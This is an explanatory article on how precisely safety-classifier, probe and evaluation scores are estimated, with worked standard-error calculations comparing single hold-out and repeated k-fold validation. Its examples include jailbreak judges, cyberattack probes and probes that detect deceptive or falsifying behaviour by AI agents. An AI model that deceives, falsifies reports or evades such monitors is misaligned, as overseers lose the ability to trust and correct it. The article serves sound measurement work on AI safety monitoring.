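# Estimating the precision of safety-classifier and evaluation scores: single hold-out versus repeated k-fold validation

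## What is a classifier or evaluation score an estimate of?

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, responses or a language model's internal activations as harmful or harmless, or sometimes as deceptive or honest. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their language models to catch misuse. In a safety evaluation, researchers give a finished language model a list of test prompts and count how often it behaves badly. Testing a classifier or running an evaluation usually produces one score from one set of prompts. A different set would have given a somewhat different score, and if part of the data was used to train the classifier, so would a different split of the same data. Before we can say how far off the score might be, we have to say what it estimates, and there are at least three candidates.

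### Classifiers and frozen models

A prompt filter classifies a user's request using only the request itself, before the language model answers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained such filters on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get instructions for building biological weapons and the rest harmless.

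A response judge labels the language model's response. This is a different task from filtering prompts, because models refuse or deflect most harmful requests. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that, in 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models, at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. If a prompt filter correctly flagged all of those prompts, using its labels to judge the responses would wrongly mark at least 93% of them as unsafe. Developers of classifiers that do both tasks report the results separately. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, uses five benchmarks for prompts and four for responses.

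A probe is the kind of classifier that needs the least compute. It is a small model, sometimes just a logistic regression, whose inputs are the hidden activations that the language model already computes as it processes a prompt. The probe outputs a score, and the prompt counts as harmful if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

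All of these need labelled examples for training, and the data used for training is no longer fit for testing. A frozen model is one that evaluators test without fitting anything on the evaluation data. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack called GCG against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection, and counted the harmful responses. They used the model's weights as Meta had released them, so all 520 requests could serve as test items. A response judge that somebody downloads and checks against human labels is also a frozen model during that check.

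### The scores

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. It combines two kinds of error that safety work usually needs to measure separately. The true positive rate (also called recall) is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four response judges with the majority verdict of human annotators on 596 completions. The best judge, a dedicated classifier from the HarmBench project, had an accuracy of 0.901 and a true positive rate of 0.974, and 83.5% of the completions it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that roughly 270 completions were harmful and 326 harmless, and that the classifier flagged about 52 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 16%. Another judge, a general-purpose model with a suitable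 prompt, flagged only 6% of the harmful completions but had an accuracy of 0.571, slightly above the roughly 0.55 it would have scored by calling every completion harmless.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising $\tau$ means fewer false alarms and more misses. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area is also the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

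A classifier can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at the threshold used in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification, one form of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.979, which means it misorders only about one in 48 pairs of positive and negative examples. But with the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it detected 18.9%. The AUROC averages over all false positive rates, most of which are too high for a product. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the area between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

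The usual score for frozen models under attack is the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or a simple search for refusal phrases. The definition of an attempt also varies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that some studies try each request once while others try it repeatedly and keep the most successful response, so their rates measure different things under the same name.

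### Three target quantities

Write $X$ for a new prompt, $Y$ for its correct label, and $g$ for a classifier whose training is over. The accuracy of this classifier on new prompts is

$$A(g) = P\big(g(X) = Y\big),$$

where the probability runs over prompts from some population. It is a fixed number for a given $g$, and nobody knows it exactly.

Now suppose the same developers had collected a different training set of the same size $n$ and run the same training code. They would have got a different classifier with a different accuracy. Averaging over all the training sets $D$ that they could have drawn gives the accuracy of the training procedure $F$:

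$$\bar{A}_n = \mathbb{E}_D\big[A(F(D))\big].$$

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, draw the same distinction in terms of error rates. They say that someone deploying a specific model cares most about its error, whereas a researcher comparing training methods may care about the average error. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, similarly say that testing a trained predictor may be enough for deployment, while the research literature is mostly about learning algorithms.

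Published safety work contains both. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many random starting points, found that the results varied a lot, and used the variation to pick out better probes. Anyone deploying the chosen probe wants to know its own error rate, and the average over the rejected ones is of little use to them. Cunningham and colleagues were comparing methods, so they averaged the scores of their trained models over three orderings of the training data. This comes closer to $\bar{A}_n$, but it leaves out the effect of changing the training set, because all the runs used the same 70,000 or so prompts. As Eve and colleagues note, picking the best of many runs can count as part of the procedure $F$, provided that the choice uses only data from the training side.

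An estimate can be better suited to one target than to another. K-fold validation trains several models and tests each on a part of the data that it was not trained on. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, this method estimates the average error over training sets more accurately than it estimates the error of the model in hand. The proof covers only that case, and safety classifiers are rarely linear regressions, but it is a reason not to treat a k-fold score as a property of the one classifier that goes into production.

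With a frozen model there is no training set to average over. The target is its mean score over the population of prompts behind the test set,

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[s],$$

where $s$ is the score on one random prompt: 1 for a correct answer or a successful attack, say, and 0 otherwise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a hypothetical and infinite "super-population" of questions. Here too a deployer asks about this particular model, on the prompts that its users and attackers will send. A researcher might ask instead whether one model is more robust than another, or whether one attack is stronger, which means comparing two values of $\mu$. Formally $\mu$ looks just like $A(g)$. The practical difference is that the data which test a frozen model did not also have to train it.

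One could object that no such population exists, since nobody draws test prompts from a register of all possible prompts, or that an evaluator may care only about the fixed list. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy is that a language model may answer the same question differently on another try. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions were included in the benchmark, so their intervals are wider, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. I assume safety claims nearly always concern generalized accuracy, because an attacker has no reason to stick to the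 published list.

It therefore matters which population one means. Chouldechova and colleagues ask red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to write down a distribution over harmful requests, the conditions of the attack and the criterion of success before comparing any rates. Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose test sets that differ from the probe's training data, for example by having much longer prompts, because the probe would be run on such prompts in production. The same probe has a different true error rate on each of these populations.

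### Bias, variance and standard error

An estimate can miss its target because of bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the target and the average estimate we would get if we repeated the whole study many times with new data. Variance measures how much the estimates from those repetitions would scatter around their average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the score.

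Testing a classifier on its own training data is the textbook example of bias. Berrar (2024) notes in *Cross-validation* that the training error tends to underestimate the true error because the model has already adapted to those examples. If a finished classifier is tested on fresh, correctly labeled prompts from the right population, its average score is an unbiased estimate of $A(g)$, whatever the number of prompts.

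For scores of 0 and 1 the standard error has a simple formula. Suppose that each of $n$ prompts independently gets a score $s_i$ of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The mean of $s_i$ is $p$. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the mean of $s_i^2$ is also $p$, and so

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_i) = \mathbb{E}[s_i^2] - \mathbb{E}[s_i]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the total number of correct answers has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is this total divided by $n$, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. That leaves a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, and

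$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In practice $p$ is unknown, so the observed score $\hat{p}$ is used in its place. The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it requires four times as many prompts.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. With many independent prompts, the score approximately follows a normal distribution. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, which gives the usual 95% interval $\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$. The 95% means that if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage. Intervals built from a standard error that is too small have poor coverage. The normal approximation is also less reliable for rates near 0 or 1. Wan and colleagues used a variant called the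 Wilson interval, which cannot extend below zero.

None of this arithmetic detects bias, which can matter a lot, as their data show. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3 under the GCG attack, the HarmBench classifier gave an attack success rate of 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 7.7%, and a human annotator, the paper's first author, gave 5.0%. With only one annotator, 5.0% is a reference point rather than a definitive rate. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the annotator's 26 successes, mostly responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's classifier flagged 34 responses that the annotator had not counted, nearly all of them refusals. At 5.0%, the standard error is just under one percentage point. A hundred times as many prompts would shrink it to about a tenth of a point, but there is no reason to expect the gap of nearly six points between the two classifiers to shrink.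 Chouldechova and colleagues say more generally that their main worry is systematic mismeasurement, not sampling variation.

### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose somebody makes 1,000 labelled prompts by writing 100 templates and producing 10 variants of each, perhaps by changing the wording or the language, and a classifier labels 90% of the prompts correctly. Prompt sets are commonly built this way. For example, about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used came from transforming a fixed set of dangerous biology questions.

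If the classifier arrived fully trained, all 1,000 prompts can test it, and the formula gives

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or 0.95 percentage points, for a 95% interval from 88.1% to 91.9%. If its developers also have to train it on these prompts, only those left out of training can give an honest test, and the developers must decide how to divide them.

Either way, the target needs to be specified, because "new prompts" could mean an eleventh variant of an existing template or prompts from templates that nobody has written yet. A deployer will normally want the score on new templates. The formula also assumes that the 1,000 results are independent, but variants of one template are related. A classifier that gets one variant wrong may well get the others wrong too, in which case 0.95 points is too small.

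## What does a single hold-out score hide?

Suppose the developers in the last example shuffle their 1,000 prompts, train the classifier on 800, and test it on the other 200. It labels 180 of the 200 correctly, so they report a score of 90%. This is a single hold-out, and any of three changes could have moved the score. If they had written other prompts, both the training set and the test set would have been different. Another shuffle would have moved prompts between the two sets. Another random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, might have produced a somewhat different classifier from the same 800 prompts.

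### Test noise and training instability

Assume for now that the prompts are independent. With 200 test prompts,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points, for a 95% interval from 85.8% to 94.2%. That is more than twice the 0.95 points for a classifier that arrives fully trained.

This interval takes the classifier as given. To see what it leaves out, let $S$ be the score of a classifier $g$ on its test prompts. As before, $A(g)$ is the true accuracy of this classifier and $\bar{A}_n$ is the average accuracy over all the training sets of the same size, here 800. Then

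$$S - \bar{A}_n = \big(S - A(g)\big) + \big(A(g) - \bar{A}_n\big).$$

The first bracket is the error from testing on a limited number of prompts. It averages to zero for every $g$, so it is uncorrelated with the second bracket, and the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid g)\big]}_{\text{test noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(A(g)\big)}_{\text{training instability}}.$$

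Eve and colleagues use this decomposition to study benchmark scores. The ordinary binomial interval covers only the test noise. It excludes training instability, which cannot be estimated from a single fit.

Training instability adds error when a hold-out score is used to estimate $\bar{A}_n$, but not when it is used to estimate $A(g)$. If the true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 2 points when the model is retrained on fresh data, the standard error for $\bar{A}_n$ rises from 2.1 to $\sqrt{2.1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.9$ points, and the binomial interval covers $\bar{A}_n$ only about 85% of the time.

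The shuffle accounts for much of the test noise. If the classifier would get the same 900 of the 1,000 prompts right whichever 800 it trained on, drawing 200 at random for the test gives scores with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, which is the split noise. Having only these 1,000 prompts adds sampling variance, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The two variances are 3.6 and 0.9 squared points, and their sum of 4.5 gives the standard error of 2.1 points. A different shuffle of the same data could easily have given 88% or 92%.

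A common response to unstable scores is to retrain several times on the same split and average the results. Eve and colleagues point out that this removes only part of the noise. Some test prompts would be misclassified by any classifier trained on this split, and retraining doesn't correct for a test set that happens to contain too many or too few of them. Suppose every fit misclassifies the same 7.5% of all prompts, has an independent 50% chance of misclassifying each prompt in another 5%, and gets the rest right. The average accuracy is 90%, and averaging over ten retrainings would lower the standard error from 2.12 to 1.98 percentage points. If the training method had no randomness, retraining would not lower the standard error.

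### A deception probe tested on 17 honest dialogues

A researcher ran into this problem with real data in an August 2026 replication of work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo had trained linear probes to tell honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The researcher first recomputed the nine published values from Apollo's released scores and got exactly the same numbers, then tried the method on five smaller open models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

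The researcher fed the small models text that the 70B model had produced, rather than having them write their own responses. The researcher then took the activations from a layer 27.5% of the way through each model, averaged them over the response tokens, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. One dataset contained 84 honest and 203 deceptive role-playing dialogues.

With a single train/test split, the AUROC on this dataset ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. A score of 0.97 would suggest a probe about as good as Apollo's, while a probe scoring 0.88 misorders one pair in eight. The test set had only about 17 honest dialogues, which the researcher thought was probably a major reason for the spread. The seed most likely changed the score by changing the split, since regularised logistic regression has a single best solution and training gets close to it from any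 starting point.

The researcher therefore switched to five-fold validation, keeping each dialogue whole within one fold, before calculating how well the probes transferred to other datasets. Each dialogue was then tested once, so all 84 honest ones counted towards the score. The researcher had set a minimum AUROC of 0.94 in advance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.9365 in the five-fold test, 0.0035 below the minimum. The smaller Llama models scored 0.863 (1 billion parameters) and 0.908 (3 billion). The researcher reported the miss, took the steady rise with model size as evidence that activation extraction was working, and went on to the transfer tests, where the probes averaged close to chance.

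Can 17 honest dialogues explain a spread of 0.09? The accuracy formula does not apply to an AUROC, because the AUROC compares pairs. With 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues in the test part (a fifth of each class) there are 697 pairs, but they are far from independent, as each honest dialogue appears in 41 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that takes this into account. For a true AUROC of $\theta$, with $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives,

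$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_+ \, n_-}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both rank above one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive ranks above two random negatives. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions. If the scores in each class follow a negative exponential distribution, one of the shapes that Hanley and McNeil consider, then

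$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

Taking $\theta = 0.93$, roughly the middle of the observed range, gives $Q_1 \approx 0.869$ and $Q_2 \approx 0.896$. With $\theta^2 \approx 0.865$, the three terms of the numerator are about 0.065, 0.170 and 0.502, so

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.737}{697}} \approx 0.033.$$

Different splits of the same 287 dialogues overlap, so their scores should scatter slightly less than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Scores from five to ten seeds would typically span 0.07 to 0.10. The small test set alone would be expected to produce about the observed spread, even if the probe itself were stable.

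The same formula, applied to all 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues with an AUROC of 0.9365, gives a standard error of 0.014. This only roughly estimates the precision of the five-fold result, because it treats five slightly different probes as one. Still, the result falls 0.0035 short of 0.94, about a quarter of a standard error, so we cannot tell from these data whether the probe's true AUROC is above or below 0.94.

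### Why the rarer class limits the precision

If one honest dialogue gets a higher deception score than every deceptive dialogue, 41 of the 697 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC falls by 1/17, or almost 0.06. A deceptive dialogue that scores below every honest one lowers the AUROC by only 1/41, or 0.024. Because there are few honest dialogues, a couple of unusual ones in the test set can account for most of the difference between 0.88 and 0.97.

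This rule of thumb assumes that the scores are about equally spread out in both classes. The exponential calculation violates that assumption. At an AUROC of 0.93, it makes the deceptive scores about 13 times as spread out as the honest ones, so the 41 deceptive dialogues contribute more of the variance than the 17 honest ones. With normal distributions of equal width instead, the standard error is 0.036, and about two thirds of the variance comes from the honest dialogues. Even with unlimited deceptive dialogues, the standard error would then fall only to 0.029.

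For error rates at a fixed threshold, the point holds without any such assumption, because the true positive rate depends only on the positives in the test set. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, monitoring usually has thousands of examples of aligned behaviour but only a handful of misaligned behaviour. They found that, with 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many negatives worked better on average than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Extra negatives are less useful for testing. If a probe catches 9 of 10 misaligned examples, the standard error of its true positive rate is about 9.5 percentage points, however many aligned examples are in the test set.

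A large evaluation can contain a small class too. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on tens of thousands of prompts in total, but apparently on only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations about security, since the false positive rates they report for that class are all multiples of 1/61. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 7 of them, or 11.48%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

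### How much the random seed matters

Kramár and colleagues also measured the effect of the seed directly by training each of their probe designs from 100 seeds on the same data. They scored the resulting probes by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. For each design, they compared two seeds: the one with the median error on a separate validation set and the one with the lowest.

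Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test error by 0.008 on average across designs, though the median reduction was only 0.003. The effect varied a lot between designs. For a linear probe that averages over tokens, the median seed had a test error of 0.064 and the chosen seed 0.062. For one of the more complex designs, the median seed had an error of 0.076 and the chosen seed 0.045. The choice of design mattered much more than the choice of seed. Among the designs compared on this point, the median seed of the best had a test error of 0.025 and that of the worst 0.064.

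The error bars on their chart measure different things. For the probes, the interval describes how much the test error would vary if they trained another 100 seeds and picked the best again. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier, they used a binomial interval, since they trained nothing and the only uncertainty came from the finite test set. They found that the probe intervals were typically wider, but these leave out noise from the finite test set. Neither interval includes the effect of collecting different training data. Someone about to deploy the chosen probe, with its seed already fixed, would need the binomial interval.

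Earlier work had ranked the sources of variance differently. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each, on five tasks from image recognition, language and biology. To imitate collecting new data, they drew training sets with replacement from the existing data and tested on the examples left over. This produced the most variance, and the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. The search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, added about as much variance as the initial weights.

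On the three classification tasks, the simple binomial formula roughly matched the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues saw when they resampled the data. They concluded that the limited size of the test sets explained most of that spread, and warned that correlated errors would widen it. This is compatible with the Gemini results, because test noise shrinks as the test set grows but variation between seeds remains. In a large evaluation with unstable probes, the seed can therefore easily matter more than test noise. With 17 honest dialogues and a logistic regression, we should expect test noise to matter more.

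### Choosing a lucky split

Trying several splits and reporting only the best score biases the estimate upward. Suppose scores on the same 1,000 prompts average 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across shuffles. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 92.9%, even though the classifier is no better. The binomial formula, applied to that score, does not account for its having been selected from ten.

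Pass marks make this worse. Suppose a probe has an average AUROC of 0.9365 over all splits, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between single splits. If the pass mark is 0.94, one split has nearly a 50% chance of reaching it. If the researcher can try five splits and keep the best, the chance rises to about 95%, assuming the results are roughly independent. This can happen without cheating if the researcher treats a low score as a sign of a bug and runs the script again.

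Kramár and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing seeds on their validation sets, but they also report results for the seed with the lowest test error. Averaged over their ten probe designs, that seed's test error was 0.021 below the median seed's, compared with 0.008 below for the seed chosen on validation data. Some of the difference may reflect a truly better probe that selection missed because the validation data differ from the test data. But no developer could have found that probe without looking at the test labels, so its score overstates what the procedure delivers.

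Automated search raises the number of attempts. The same team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best-scoring versions, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The validation error fell sharply early in the run, but the team attributes much of this drop to lucky seeds, and the designs improved less on the test data than on the validation data. They reduced the problem by averaging results across several seeds for each design.

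### When one hold-out is enough

One advantage of a single hold-out is that it needs only one fit, which matters when the classifier is a fine-tuned language model and not a logistic regression. It also tests the model that will go into production, whereas a five-fold score comes from five other classifiers. That second advantage is lost if the developers later retrain the model on all the data.

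The developers can also choose what to hold out, as Kramár and colleagues did with their very long prompts. A random shuffle would have put such prompts in both the training and test sets, so the test would no longer have shown how well the probe works on prompts unlike those in its training data.

Test noise stops being a problem with enough independent test prompts. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.1 points with 200 prompts, 0.67 with 2,000 and 0.21 with 20,000. A deployer who wants to know $A(g)$ has little reason to re-split the data at that size. The Gemini evaluation contains 17,108 jailbreak prompts, but the team made them by applying a list of known jailbreaks to a much smaller set of harmful requests, so the effective number of independent prompts may be far lower.

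When data is scarce, a single hold-out can give a more precise score only by leaving less data for training. To bring the deception probe's standard error down to 0.014 with one split, the researcher would have had to test on all 84 honest dialogues, leaving none for training.

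## How does repeated k-fold validation work, and how much precision does it add?

A single hold-out tests the classifier on only some of the labelled prompts. K-fold validation tests it on all of them, one part (or fold) at a time, and repeated k-fold validation does this several times with different divisions of the data. *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation* (Vanwinckelen and Blockeel, 2012) reports that Kohavi (1995) recommended tenfold validation for choosing between learning methods and suggested that repeating it might work even better, but did not try it.

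### The procedure

For $n$ labelled prompts, $k$ folds and $R$ repetitions, the steps are:

1. Write down the whole training procedure, including every choice that depends on data, such as which layer's activations to use, when to stop training and where to set the threshold.
2. Shuffle the harmful and the harmless prompts separately, and deal each class evenly into $k$ folds. This is stratification by class.
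3. Set one fold aside, run the whole training procedure on the other $k-1$ folds, and score the resulting classifier on the fold set aside. Do the same for every other fold.
4. Average the $n$ results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles until there are $R$ averages, and average those.

With 1,000 prompts, five folds and ten repetitions, the developers train 50 classifiers, each on 800 prompts. This produces 10,000 test results, ten for each prompt, but the results still come from only 1,000 prompts.

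Stratification matters most when one class is small. The deception dataset described earlier had 84 honest dialogues out of 287. Dividing the dialogues by class puts 16 or 17 honest ones in each of five folds, while a plain shuffle would put anywhere from about 11 to 23 in a fold. Eve and colleagues found that stratifying made almost no difference for three image classifiers on a dataset with balanced classes. For a fourth network, which had barely learned anything and often gave nearly the same answer for every image, stratifying halved the variance of single-split accuracy. They recommend stratification for any classification task because it takes no extra work.

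Mistakes are easiest to make during the tuning in step 1. Suppose a developer computes the five-fold score for each of 30 layers and reports the score of the best one. Every test fold has then influenced the choice of layer, so the score is too high, just as the best score from several random splits would be. The developer can avoid this by dividing each set of 800 training prompts again, choosing the layer on that inner division, and only then testing on the 200 prompts set aside. The five classifiers may end up using different layers, which is fine if the goal is to measure the performance of the whole procedure. Similarly, if a threshold is meant to give a 2% false positive rate, the developer has to set it with training prompts and accept whatever rate it produces on the test fold.

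Monte Carlo splitting replaces the partition with independent random splits. For each split, the developers draw 200 prompts at random, train on the other 800 and test on the 200. After five splits they have again run 1,000 tests, but the tests are spread unevenly across the prompts. On average, 328 of the 1,000 prompts have had no test, 410 have had one, and 262 have had two or more. The advantage is that the developers can stop after any number of splits and freely choose the size of the test part.

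### What the average estimates

Each classifier in a five-fold run trains on 800 prompts, whereas the final classifier will probably train on all 1,000. More data usually helps, so the score tends to slightly understate the final classifier's performance. Bates and colleagues note that for models with a fixed number of parameters, this bias typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so it is negligible compared with the standard error in large samples. The bias can be appreciable for methods that pick a few useful features out of very many, because a little more data may change how these methods behave considerably. More folds reduce the bias because each classifier trains on more prompts (900 with ten folds).

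The k-fold score also estimates average performance over training sets better than it estimates the performance of the final classifier, and using more folds does not fix this. Bates and colleagues give a proof for ordinary least squares. A least-squares fit splits the observed outcomes into fitted values, which depend on the estimated coefficients, and residuals, which are what is left over. If the noise is normal with constant variance, the coefficients and the residuals are independent given the features. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, and the k-fold score depends only on the residuals. So, given the features, the score does not indicate whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual.

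Bates and colleagues restate this by imagining a second dataset with the same features as the first but freshly drawn outcomes. Its k-fold score would estimate the error of the model trained on the first dataset just as well as the first dataset's own k-fold score does.

How much this matters depends on the number of features. If the number of features stays fixed while the dataset grows, the two targets soon differ by much less than the standard error, and the distinction matters little in practice. If it grows in proportion to the dataset, the difference remains comparable to the standard error. The theorem applies only when there are more data points than features. A probe with a few hundred training dialogues and several thousand activations doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem suggests that the difference may matter for probes but doesn't prove it.

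As an estimate of this particular model's error, the score has an expected squared error approximately equal to the sum of its squared bias, its variance, and the variance of the model's true error around its average. Repeating the k-fold run can lower only the score's variance.

### The floor under repetition

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, work out by how much. Write $\hat{A}_{k,R}$ for the score from $R$ repetitions of k-fold validation, $D$ for the dataset, and $\mu_k(D)$ for the average score over all possible partitions of $D$ into $k$ folds. For a given dataset, the $R$ repetitions are independent draws from these partitions, so their average scatters around $\mu_k(D)$ with a variance proportional to $1/R$. But $\mu_k(D)$ itself would have been different with another dataset. Adding the two sources gives

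$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_{k,R}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu_k(D)\big)}_{\text{sampling variance}} + \frac{1}{R}\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_{k,1}\mid D)\big]}_{\text{split noise}}.$$

The formula is exact for every sample size. Repetition divides the split noise by $R$ but does not change the sampling variance. Going from one repetition to ten therefore removes nine tenths of the split noise, and any further repetitions can remove only the remaining tenth.

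The formula does not give the size of the split noise. Suppose the prompts are independent and, as in the earlier case, every classifier gets the same 900 of the 1,000 right. Any partition gives a score of exactly 90%, so the split noise is zero, as it would be for a frozen model, and ten repetitions are no better than one.

Suppose instead that every classifier gets the same 800 prompts right and, depending on its random seed, has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 200 right. The average accuracy is again 90%, but a second run of five-fold validation would give a somewhat different score. O'Connell and Speiser exclude the effect of seeds by holding them fixed or averaging over them. If each repetition uses fresh seeds, we can count their effect as part of the split noise, and the formula has the same form.

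### Why Monte Carlo splitting needs more fits

O'Connell and Speiser also compare k-fold validation with Monte Carlo splitting. Let $v_i$ be prompt $i$'s share of all the tests, so that the shares add up to 1. If the prompts are independent, the part of the variance that comes from which prompts get tested is proportional to

$$\sum_i v_i^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \sum_i \Big(v_i - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^2.$$

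This is smallest when all the shares are equal, and k-fold validation makes them equal by construction. In Monte Carlo splitting with $S$ splits and a test share $q$, the number of times a prompt gets tested follows a binomial distribution, and on average the sum comes to

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1-q}{qS}\right).$$

With a test share of 20%, that is 80% more than the minimum after 5 splits and 8% more after 50. The prompts' shares in training are also uneven, which adds a similar but smaller term. O'Connell and Speiser say that k-fold validation is better "at first order" because the main penalty is of the same order as the variance.

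The standard errors for the two imaginary classifiers follow from these formulas. In percentage points, they are:

| Design | Classifiers trained | Same errors in every fit | Errors vary with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out of 200 | 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Monte Carlo, 5 splits | 5 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| Five-fold, once | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Monte Carlo, 50 splits | 50 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Five-fold, ten times | 50 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
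| Either method, unlimited | – | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Replacing a single hold-out with one five-fold run more than halves the standard error in both columns. Repeating the five-fold run reduces it further only for the classifier whose errors vary.

All of this assumes that observations are independent. O'Connell and Speiser suggest dependent observations as a topic for future work. The prompts in the example share templates, so they are not independent, and the table's figures are too optimistic for them.

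### Do more folds make the score noisier?

Many textbooks and papers say that using more folds increases the variance of the estimate, because the training sets then overlap more. The classifiers become more alike and their scores more correlated, and averaging correlated scores removes less noise. Kohavi's experiments, as Vanwinckelen and Blockeel summarise them, also showed less bias but more variance as $k$, the number of folds, increased.

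O'Connell and Speiser dispute this. They accept that overlapping training sets make the test results correlated, but show that at first order the total effect is the same for every $k$, because when training sets overlap more, each prompt has less influence on each classifier. With two folds, one unusual prompt is in one of the two training sets and makes up 1/500 of it, so its average share of the training data is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{500} = \tfrac{1}{1000}$. With ten folds, it is in nine of the ten training sets but makes up only 1/900 of each, so its average share is still $\tfrac{9}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{900} = \tfrac{1}{1000}$.

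A smaller, second-order effect remains, and it usually favours more folds. Leave-one-out validation, where every prompt is its own fold, has only one possible partition and therefore no split noise. O'Connell and Speiser prove that it has the lowest variance of any k-fold design, up to terms that vanish faster than $1/n^2$, provided that the sampling variance does not rise as the training sets get larger. They consider such a rise counterintuitive but give examples where it happens.

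They tested the theory by simulation, using a simple method that predicts each outcome from a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby training points. At 250 observations, the variance of both the squared error and the Brier score (the squared error of predicted probabilities) fell steadily as the number of folds rose from two to five, to ten, and then to leave-one-out. Across all the designs, metrics and sample sizes, the measured variances were between 0.8% below and 6% above the predictions that included second-order terms. The first-order formula was off by up to 23%, so the second-order terms matter at a few hundred observations. The simulation covered only one method with two features, which is much simpler than a fine-tuned language model.

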